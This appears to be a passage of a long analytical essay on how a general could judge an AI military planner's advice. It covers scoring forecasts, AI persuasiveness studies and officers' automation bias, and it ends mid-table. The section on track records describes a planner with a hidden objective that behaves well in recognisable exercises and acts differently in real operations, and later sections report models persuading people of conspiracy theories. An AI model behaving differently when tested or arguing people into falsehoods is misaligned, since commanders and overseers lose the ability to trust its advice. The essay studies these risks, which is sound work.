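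If an AI planner is better than any officer, it is also unclear who could mark its plans. Human markers might reject a brilliant plan because it looks odd, or accept a bad one because its flaw is too subtle for them. Suppose 80% of a tool's plans would work, and the markers accept 95% of those and 40% of the rest. The tool scores 84%. If its developers then train it on those marks until the markers accept 90% of the unworkable plans, its score rises to 94%, even though no more of its plans would work. Such a score measures officers' approval, so it has the same faults as training on approval.

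Markers can avoid some of this by checking quantities that don't depend on taste, such as whether the fuel lasts. They could also run the plan in a simulation and see who holds the far bank at the end. They don't have to be better planners than the machine to see that, but the result depends on how the simulated enemy behaves.

### Which parts of the northern plan she can check

The northern plan is really a bundle of claims, and the general can check some of them much sooner than others.

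| Claim | Possible test | When she learns the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The approach road will carry bridging vehicles after rain | Drive a loaded vehicle along it | Before she decides |
| The division has enough fuel for the new order of march | Redo the sums | Before she decides |
| The bridge will be ready in time | Rehearsal or wargame | Partly before, fully on the day |
| The enemy's guns are short of ammunition | Watch how much they fire | Partly before, fully on the day |
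| The enemy's reserve could reach the southern site before the bridge is complete | Wargame | Perhaps never, if she crosses in the north |
| The enemy will not respond by widening the war | Nothing reliable | Weeks later |

Fuel, timing and routes are the easiest to check, and are close to what the viability score in DASH-3 covered. She should have her staff check them, because a planner that gets the fuel wrong should not be trusted on anything else. But a competent planner will nearly always pass these checks, whether or not it has chosen the better site.

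A wargame can partly test the middle of the list. It might show that two columns need the same road at the same hour, or that the plan collapses if the enemy does one of five obvious things. It is less useful for predicting which of the five the enemy will choose. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that the Air Force plans to use the same AI tools to explore options for its own side and for the simulated enemy. Eliahu Niewood, who leads this work, said that the service does not really know how to represent the fog of war, and that adversaries may think differently. If one model plays both sides, the simulated enemy may never try a move that the planner has overlooked, so the plan would survive the wargame for the same reason that a copy of the planner would fail to criticise it: both share the planner's blind spots.

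Success in one kind of exercise may also not predict success in another. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models when there was no deadline but only 33% of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. The samples are small, but an army that had tested only one kind of crisis would have picked the wrong model for the other. Since the general has two days to cross, she would want to know whether the planner's record comes from exercises with a deadline.

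Escalation is the hardest to test. No model in Payne's simulated crises chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. These results don't show whether a real government would behave the same way. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning, but there have been few nuclear crises to calibrate against.

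### Getting results sooner

The general can begin scoring the planner before the campaign is over. She could ask it for predictions that can be checked before she has to decide, such as whether the enemy's guns will fire more than 200 shells tonight, or whether the armoured reserve will still be west of the railway at dawn. Twenty of these would give her a short record by tomorrow, about the same enemy and based on the same stream of reports. Her staff should choose the questions, because the planner could otherwise raise its score by choosing easy ones.

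She should ask for probabilities and score them. One common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The version used here subtracts the result from 1, so higher scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.99 if the event happens and 0.19 if it doesn't. A planner whose 90% forecasts are right nine times in ten averages 0.91. If they are right only six times in ten, it averages 0.67, which is worse than the 0.75 it would get by forecasting 50% every time. The method therefore penalises false confidence, which might have helped the planner win its arguments.

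This would be a good test of how well the planner reads the enemy's present condition, but a weaker one of whether it can foresee how the enemy will react to a division in the water. She might also trust a short record too soon. In *Track Records*, Huang built a computer model in which simulated scientists estimated how often a biased coin landed heads. Each could see everyone's complete and correctly scored record. When they adjusted their opinions towards those of the best performers, they became less accurate on average than when they worked alone. Some had good records at first only because they were lucky, and their errors spread to everyone else. The scientists did much better if they waited for 50 predictions before listening to anyone.

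Huang doubts that people can usually wait that long, and a general with two days certainly can't. Her model is very simple, but armies could easily make the same mistake. Suppose five divisions adopt whichever planner did best in its first two exercises and disband the staffs that produced rival plans. If the planner had just been lucky, nobody would be left to produce the better plans that would show this. Keeping some human staffs and rival systems at work on the same problems would cost money, but it would let armies keep comparing the planner's plans with others.

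### A good record and a different objective

A long, honestly kept record in exercises would show that the planner is competent, but not that it shares the general's objective. In the earlier example, training had led the planner to put great weight on low losses in the first week, at the expense of the next operation. If every exercise ends after three days, a planner with that objective and one with the general's own would make the same recommendations and earn the same scores. Two hundred successes would then be equally likely with either planner (a likelihood ratio of 1), so they would not help her tell which one she has. Longer exercises could distinguish the two, but only if someone had thought of that objective and designed an exercise in which it would change the planner's recommendations.

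A planner that can tell an exercise from a real operation could behave differently in each. Exercises are not hard to recognise. In DASH-3, for instance, Henley reports that people introduced airfield closures and delays by hand because the simulation could not fully include the weather. Nothing suggests that the tools in DASH-3 exploited this. But a planner with its own objective could build an excellent record on the problems that officers score, and then act on that objective at a single crossing that mattered. The students who had seen their adviser proved right four times out of four were the most likely to follow its advice when it was wrong.

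After a failure, the general would still have to work out what kind of failure it was. In the first of the four experiments on trust, participants with feedback knew that the always-wrong adviser was unreliable but could not tell why. On a seven-point scale, they rated honest error at 5.7 as an explanation and deliberate deception at 5.9. The general might do better by looking at what the planner's failures have in common. Honest mistakes should leave the division badly placed in many different ways, so if eleven of twelve failures spared the division losses in the first week but left it too far from the next set of bridges, she should suspect the planner's objective. But she would need a dozen failures to see the pattern, and a very good planner might not fail that often.

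## Does AI persuade better when it is right?

The planner's win over the staff is evidence that the northern river site is better only if winning would have been harder had that site been worse. Researchers can test this by making an AI argue for right and wrong answers and comparing how many people it persuades. They have done so with quiz questions and conspiracy theories, but apparently not with military plans. The most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders used political opinions, which have no answer key, so it can't directly show whether AI persuades better when it is right. But it comes closest to explaining why AI wins.

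### Out-arguing champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 listeners. In most of them, a listener rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

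The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the neutral chat, and the AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. The AI systems also beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. None of the 275 people assessed individually in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

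Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the listener, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. But their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

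The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With both limits in place, the measured difference between the AI and the debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

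AI's lead extended to actions as well as opinions. In the last experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This may reassure people who worry about elections, but it is less help to the general, who has to choose a site within two days.

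### Persuading by the number of claims

The fast AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, such as those with elite debaters or with the slowed AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If people were persuaded by accuracy, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

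Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Listeners who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned as much as those who heard accurate ones.

It isn't clear why the number of claims matters. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular listener. Listeners may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, much as a novice does when she counts unanswered points. Slowing the AI lowered listeners' ratings of its argument strength by about 12 points out of 100, even though it defended the same positions.

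But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. The coached debaters made 54% more claims, or 1.6 extra per conversation, so they must have gone from about three to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive, so the debaters' claims were each more persuasive on average. There were also only thirteen groups, and a persuader who makes more claims will usually make more accurate ones too, so the effects of total claims and accurate claims are hard to separate.

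An earlier and larger study had similar results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. They estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training they had tried would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Conversations of this kind contained 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. A listener facing the most persuasive AI would therefore hear about three times as many accurate claims as usual, and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

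Inaccuracy did not seem to cause the extra persuasion. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, although this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They lean towards seeing the errors as a by-product of the model having to produce many claims quickly.

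Even if they are right, the general still has a problem. A planner may gain nothing from making false claims, but if those claims don't make it less persuasive either, its wins are not evidence that it is right.

### Right answers against wrong ones

In the first experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, most of them while chatting with a human or AI persuader. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The researchers paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for getting quiz takers to choose the assigned answer. A follow-up used a different AI and some different questions.

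| Persuader | Correct with no persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer | Wrong answers it put right | Right answers it spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid people | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 26% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 41% | 22% |
| DeepSeek v3 (follow-up) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 34% | 23% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published averages, assuming that nobody moved away from the answer the persuader was defending. Most people knew the right answer to begin with, so a truthful persuader had little room to improve their scores and a deceptive one had plenty of room to lower them. The columns adjust for this. They show that the paid human persuaders were about 2.4 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. The ratio was about 1.9 for Claude and 1.4 for DeepSeek.

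Truth therefore still helped the AI persuaders, though apparently less than it helped human persuaders. But much of that help may have come from the quiz takers, because someone with the right answer often has a reason for it and is hard to talk out of it, while someone with the wrong answer may only be guessing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found a clear advantage for truth only among people who were already confident. The general can use existing knowledge to resist a false claim about the northern road, but not one about the enemy's ammunition.

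Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, mainly when it was defending wrong answers. Its success rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question for wrong answers, but did not clearly fall for right ones. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. They went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% of the time afterwards. For human persuaders, the rate hardly fell in the same situation. So people can get a rough sense of an AI's track record without anyone marking its answers, if they sometimes know the answer themselves.

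The same paper suggests that Claude persuaded partly by sounding certain, with words such as "absolutely" and "completely". In the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, however, the AI systems used fewer such words than the human persuaders and were still more persuasive, so the general has no reason to be less careful with an adviser that sounds modest.

Conspiracy theories allow a more direct comparison, because people can start out unsure about them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were uncertain about, then instructed an AI to argue for or against it. Fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false, so the AI was nearly always right when it argued against one.

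The AI gained little from being right. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference between the two effects could easily be chance. Listeners rated the arguments for the conspiracy as slightly stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84 for the arguments against it. GPT-4o with its usual safeguards produced similar results.

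Arguing for the truth did produce very large changes of mind more often. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of people who heard the case against the theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. A general who switched from being nearly sure of the southern site to nearly sure of the northern one might take some comfort from this, but the result is exploratory and concerns beliefs about chemtrails and moon landings.

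Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments made much more difference. It cut the AI's success in promoting conspiracies from 11.9 points to 4.6, but hardly changed its success in arguing against them. In some conversations the model started to present facts for the conspiracy and ended up arguing against it. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against conspiracies when the researchers told it to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly promoted the conspiracies as instructed, and persuaded people of falsehoods about as well as the earlier models had, or better.

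In these experiments, truth had an advantage mainly because of how the AI behaved, and hardly at all because listeners could detect falsehood. If the general knew that her planner would refuse to defend a plan it judged bad, she could learn something from its willingness to argue for one. She would have to learn about that refusal from its developers or from tests, because she could not infer it from how well the planner argued. Its willingness to argue would also be informative only where the planner's own judgment is correct, as GPT-5.2's is about the moon landings.

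### Defending a position the model holds

An AI planner might argue better for a plan it believes in, even if listeners cannot tell true claims from false ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. They asked four models each question several times, with rewordings, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer. The models then argued for and against their own positions, and a less capable AI, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

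All four models won more often when they defended positions they held, both in debates and in consultancy, where a model had no opponent. But when a different AI judge compared single arguments side by side, it preferred the ones that went against the model's beliefs, rating them clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to include more evidence and more attacks on the other side. A general who graded the planner's arguments one at a time might therefore give the highest marks to those that went against the planner's beliefs.

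The researchers suggest that lying takes effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they doubt how far this applies to AI. The judge's own opinions may explain the wins more simply. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question in roughly 78% to 86% of repeated trials, whoever was defending it, so its opinions probably mattered a lot. If it shares most of the other models' opinions, they would win more often when defending their own positions because it already agreed with them.

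Even if models do argue better for what they believe, their persuasiveness would be only indirect evidence about the river. A planner that has misread the supply traffic sincerely believes that the enemy's guns are short of ammunition, and it would argue for this as well as if it were true. Sincerity would matter more to a general who suspects a hidden objective, since a planner that privately preferred another site might defend the northern one less well. But when Carro, Mester and colleagues described a judge who leaned against what the models believed, the models often chose to argue the judge's side. A planner that knows which site the general favours might do the same.

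### Unanswered points and speed

Goldman's novice looks for the expert whose points go unanswered. This is reasonable between two people partly because they think and speak at similar speeds, so the one who stops replying has probably run out of knowledge. When one side is a fast AI, a point can go unanswered because the human didn't have time to answer it.

A person writing at the elite debaters' pace would need more than eight minutes to produce as many words as the AI did in one reply. Answering a claim usually takes longer than making one, because someone has to check whether it is true. The intelligence officer may know exactly what is wrong with the planner's reading of the supply traffic and still be writing his second answer when the planner makes its twentieth claim. The general would see nineteen unanswered claims and take them as evidence of the planner's dialectical superiority.

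Speaking order can have a similar effect. In some of the debates run by Carro, Mester and colleagues, one model spoke second in every round and so had the last word. The judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. When one side always speaks last, its final points go unanswered, so the general should either leave those points out of her count or let her staff speak last.

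Most of this evidence comes from conversations in which nobody argued for the other side. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the scene in the general's headquarters. Llama 3.1 405B, a model well behind today's best, took part in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people judged each debate without knowing who the speakers were. The AI won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21 on average score. It scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality.

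An even record is much weaker than the clear leads that AI systems had in one-to-one conversation. The older model may explain the difference, or it may be harder to win by saying more when an opponent answers back. The judges' own opinions also tended to move towards whichever side they thought had won. Goldman defends this step from winning to being believed, although some judges may have named as the winner the side they already found convincing. The motions had no right answer, so nobody can say whether the better side won more often.

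Other evidence suggests that it helps to have someone who can rebut the AI. After an AI had argued for a conspiracy, Costello and colleagues had a second AI rebut its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended up lower than before the first conversation. The researchers also told people that the first AI had misled them, so the drop can't be attributed to the rebuttals alone. In a later experiment, similar corrections did not undo the effect of truthful arguments. When Carro and colleagues gave people two opposing AIs of equal strength, most of those who changed their minds moved to the true side.

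A long list of claims is still some evidence of expertise, because an adviser usually has to know something about a river to make 37 relevant claims about it. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same later training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, as expected if knowledge helps with both. In the 2026 experiments, some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, although others were far less accurate. An army that chose one of the accurate models would get a planner whose many claims were mostly true.

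But the number of claims can change while knowledge stays the same. One version of GPT-4o made fewer than 10 claims per conversation when the researchers told it to use other strategies, and more than 25 when they told it to rely on information. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The slowed AI had the same knowledge as the fast one, yet it moved opinions by 4.2 points less. If part of the planner's win came from speed, that part is not evidence that it has more knowledge than the staff.

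The general could remove some of that part herself by limiting the planner to six points on one page and giving her officers until evening to answer them. Whether a point went unanswered would then depend more on what the officers know and less on how fast they type. The planner would presumably choose its six most convincing points, and nobody has tested whether a slowed AI wins more often when it is right. Still, the rule would take only a few hours.

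She could also have the officers check a few of the planner's claims at random, so that the claims they had no time for would not count in its favour. Costello and colleagues' figures give an idea of what this might be worth. When ordinary GPT-4o argued against conspiracies, 4.5% of its main factual claims were false, and when it argued for them, 22.8% were. If planners were like this, and the officers checked six random claims and found nothing false, the likelihood ratio in favour of the planner's site would be

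(0.955 / 0.772)⁶ ≈ 3.6

which would raise her confidence from 50% to about 78%. However, when the researchers told the model to be accurate, the shares of false claims were 4.0% and 5.9%, and the same six checks would have a ratio of only about 1.1. That model could still mislead people a little, by choosing true facts that pointed the wrong way and leaving out the context. Random checks work against a planner that invents things. Against one that selects, the officers would have to notice what it left out.

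### Right and wrong plans before expert judges

The listeners in these studies were members of the public, mostly discussing politics or trivia with a stranger, and most of them heard only one side. The general, by contrast, has professional knowledge, a staff that objects, and a strong reason to get the answer right. Her knowledge may protect her a little. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But that comparison did not test whether better-informed listeners favour the truth.

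An army could run an experiment to test whether an AI persuades better when it is right. It would need planning problems with two plans each, one clearly better than the other. The problems should be invented, because an AI has read how the historical ones ended. The army could simulate each plan many times against a range of enemies, keep only the pairs in which the same plan nearly always did better, and count that plan as the right answer. The answers would be only as reliable as the simulated enemies, but they would not depend on anyone's opinion of the arguments.

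The planner would then argue against a competent human staff, with officers who have held command as judges. A coin toss would decide whether it defended the better plan or the worse one. The judges would estimate the probability that each plan was better, before and after the exchange. In a second version, the planner would choose its own plan. The general needs both results, because the first measures how much the planner's arguments help judges identify the better plan, while the second also reflects how well it chooses a plan.

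The army would also have to repeat the experiment with planners of increasing skill, as earlier work on debate has done. Khan and colleagues used some judges' preferences to make AIs more persuasive. As the AIs became more persuasive, judges' accuracy rose with debate and fell with consultancy, even among judges whose preferences had not been used. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) measured debaters' skill by how often they won and compared it with the judges' accuracy.

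The experiment should raise a military planner's skill in three separate ways, by improving its planning, by training it to win approval, and by letting it write more and faster. Each could have a different effect on the likelihood ratio of a win. If the ratio fell only when the planner wrote more, a word limit would be enough to restore Goldman's indicator. If it fell when the planner trained on approval, the general would need to know about that training before she could infer anything from a win. If it fell even when the planner only became better at planning, the indicator would fail for the most capable advisers, however honestly their developers had built them. A further round against an equally skilled AI would test whether debate raises the ratio again.

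The number of exchanges needed depends on the size of the difference the army wants to detect. Suppose the planner wins 75% of the time with the better plan and 50% with the worse one. About 55 exchanges of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the planner instead wins 96% and 94% of the time, the army would need about 1,860 of each. It could reasonably stop long before that, since a difference of two percentage points should hardly affect which site a general chooses.

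## Do officers defer to AI advice, and do explanations change that?

A planner that argues well for bad plans is dangerous only if officers act on its arguments. Researchers call wrongly following a machine's advice automation bias, and wrongly rejecting it algorithm aversion. The same officer can be prone to both, for example by accepting a machine's mistakes about aircraft but rejecting its good advice about roads.

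### Cadets identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. These 702 people came from an experiment on 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024.

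Participants saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds an adviser then suggested an answer, and they could keep their own or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether they called the adviser an algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its suggestion was right.

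In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These rates understate how easily both groups were misled, because the AI was wrong in only about half of those rounds. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

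The paper also reports algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public, which would make it far more common than automation bias. This is probably an artefact of how the rounds were counted. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 519. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed. If so, a cadet who had the right answer, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would count as having rejected good advice.

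The cadets' 77% accuracy in practice rounds allows a rough correction. The AI was right in about 258 of the 516 rounds, and cadets kept their first answer in 229 of these. If their first answers were as accurate here as in practice, about 199 of the 229 already agreed with the AI. That leaves about 59 of the 258 rounds in which the cadet was wrong at first, and the cadet switched in 29 of them. On these assumptions, cadets took good advice about half the time when they needed it, and took bad advice about one time in ten when their first answer was right. This would be a respectable performance. If their initial accuracy was 85%, they would have taken needed advice nearer three-quarters of the time.

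### Whether training made the difference

Cadets take courses on military technology and learn to work with AI tools, and West Point made humans and machines its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits this training, but the experiment included no training. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training probably helped but say they cannot prove it.

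The two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the public, and 59% had studied science or engineering, compared with 36%. They had volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit. They also answered three years later, after many people had used ChatGPT and seen AI give confident wrong answers for the first time.

The cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between friend and foe. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a noisy measure of skill, so the adjustment may not have removed all of the effect of skill.

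After the researchers accounted for which group each person belonged to, knowledge of AI did not clearly predict who followed bad advice, which casts some doubt on the idea that AI education protected the cadets. The larger 2024 study did find that people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much and that people who knew more did so less. The smaller comparison may have missed a real effect, or the cadets may have learned caution from military training in general. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the US military today.

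Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Giving weight to testing is sensible and fits the view that commanders should judge advisers by results, but it depends on somebody having described the tests honestly.

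In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

### Israeli personnel approving strikes

For *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The participants decided whether to approve strikes, using intelligence from either the AI system or human intelligence officers.

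In a study described in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), officers approved more strikes when the intelligence came from humans than when it came from AI, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. More detailed information closed this gap, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

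The result surprised people partly because of earlier reporting from Gaza. According to Fortune (2024), Israeli intelligence sources described an AI system called Lavender, which at one point listed up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The sources put its accuracy at 90% and reported little human review. If one in ten of those names was wrong, about 3,700 of the people listed were not militants.

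A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) pointed to reports that operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, and wondered whether the participants behaved differently because researchers were watching them. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the individual operators may not have been biased towards the machine. An army can defer to an AI by making deference a rule, which an experiment on individual judgement would not detect.

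"No evidence of automation bias" is also a weaker finding than it sounds. If officers approved 60% of unsound strikes recommended by a human and 50% of those recommended by an AI, a comparison of this kind would count their lower trust in the AI as algorithm aversion, even though they still approved half of its mistakes.

### Explanations and wrong advice

The general needs to know whether the explanations in *Black Box Warfare* led participants to accept more wrong recommendations as well as more right ones. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces, explanations reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account gives separate approval rates for sound and unsound strikes, and the general can't work out the answer from the overall rate.

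For example, suppose half of the strikes a system recommends are sound. Without explanations, officers approve 60% of the sound strikes and 40% of the unsound ones, or 50% overall. With explanations, they approve 60% overall. They might now approve 80% of the sound strikes and still 40% of the unsound ones, which raises the likelihood ratio of an approval from 1.5 to 2. Or they might approve 65% and 55%, which lowers the ratio to about 1.2. The officers trust the system more in both cases, but they have become better at judging its recommendations only in the first.

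The kind of explanation probably matters too. A reader's summary beneath Schneier's post describes the explanations as three points of source data shown with each strike. An officer can check source data. Showing it is more like the planner telling the general which six reports mention the enemy's ammunition than the planner defending its reading of them for an hour. Another reader objected that an officer who sees some of the inputs cannot tell whether the system has withheld others. The same problem arises with an adviser that misleads by selecting true facts.

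Written reasons have done less well in at least one civilian experiment. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes a study in which 228 experienced evaluators assessed nearly 50 entries to an innovation competition at MIT. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers found that a rationale could make a recommendation more persuasive without making decisions more accurate. They measured accuracy against the opinions of four human experts, who may have misjudged the entries, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment with known answers.

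Kahn and colleagues reach a similar view from earlier research, reporting that the best designs against automation bias make people examine a machine's output critically and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A planner that showed a general where to send an engineer to check its plan would probably protect her more than one that gave her a better briefing.

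### Why the results differ

The two studies measured different things, so comparing them does not show that young civilians trust machines too much and soldiers trust them too little.

| | West Point | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 officer cadets | 2,015 military personnel |
| Decision | Is this aircraft friendly or hostile? | Should this strike go ahead? |
| What the AI supplied | A suggested answer | Intelligence for a strike, with more detail in some cases |
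| What counted as aversion | Not switching to the AI's correct answer | Approving fewer strikes when the intelligence came from an AI |
| Imagined cost of a mistake | A misidentified aircraft | Civilian deaths |

The cadets showed no clear preference between an AI and a human, while the Israeli personnel preferred the human. This comparison is the closest the studies come to a shared measure. The stakes may explain the difference. A person who approves a strike on an AI's advice may feel more responsible for the deaths than one who relied on a colleague, and can avoid that feeling by refusing. Participants in the West Point task could not refuse, because they had to call the aircraft either friendly or hostile.

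The river crossing is more like the aircraft task in this respect, because the general has to cross somewhere and soldiers may die at either site. Reluctance to kill on a machine's advice would not obviously lead her to favour the southern site, although she might find it easier to explain a disaster if her own staff had planned the crossing.

People also rely less on a machine when they can see the answer themselves. The Australian Army Research Centre reports experiments in which AI inputs made no detectable difference to decisions, apparently because participants were confident in what they perceived directly. The researchers caution against assuming the same would be true on a real battlefield. The general can inspect the northern road, but nobody at her headquarters can observe where the enemy's armoured reserve will be tomorrow.

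The harder rounds of the West Point experiment resembled the general's position. In these, the researchers completely hid one of the aircraft's three identifying features, so participants could not confirm the answer by looking. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out when they calculated automation bias, because a participant could not have known that the advice was wrong. That is a fair way to define a mistake, but it means the reassuring figures describe officers who could check the advice, while the general depends most on the planner when she cannot.

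The experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine did not alert them. A general would make this kind of error if she never considered a third crossing site because the planner did not mention it, however sceptical she was of the two sites it did discuss.

### An adviser that answers back

The cadets in the study received a suggestion and accepted or refused it, with no conversation, although Defense One describes automation bias in the study as trusting "a mistaken chatbot". The published accounts of the Israeli experiments do not describe an adviser that could answer questions either. Christopher Whyte's crisis simulations with military and policy professionals, which the VCU Wilder School describes, compared having no AI with having an AI that supported decisions or made them. The simulations varied the AI's authority, so they don't show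 how much its arguments matter.

No published experiment appears to have let an AI answer officers' objections at length and then measured whether they chose better or worse plans. Results from simpler advisers may be a poor guide. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work on why persuasiveness scores are not comparable between systems that differ in interactivity. In the experiments on trust in AI advisers, students gave in to a false claim more than twice as often after a conversation as after a one-line message. An officer who is reluctant to take a machine's word might be much less reluctant after it has answered many of her objections. Her professional knowledge would help her resist persuasion, but people who knew more about a political issue were only slightly harder for an AI to persuade.

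An army could test this with the pairs of invented plans from the experiment on whether AI persuades better when it is right. Serving officers would first choose a plan and record how confident they were. An AI would then recommend one of the two. Researchers would randomly assign each officer to see only the name of the recommended plan, to read a page of reasons as well, or to question the AI for an hour. The officers would then choose again. In some sessions a human adviser would deliver the AI's replies as if they were his own, to separate the effect of the arguments from the officers' feelings about machines.

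The researchers should report separately how often officers abandoned a worse plan on good advice and how often they abandoned a better plan on bad advice. They would also need to vary how reliable the AI was, because the same behaviour can help with one adviser and do harm with another. Suppose officers working alone pick the better plan 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. After a bare recommendation, they accept 50% of the good advice that contradicts them and 20% of the bad. After an hour of argument, they accept 90% of both. The share who end up with the better plan would be:

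| How often the AI recommends the better plan | After a bare recommendation | After an hour of argument |
|---|---|---|
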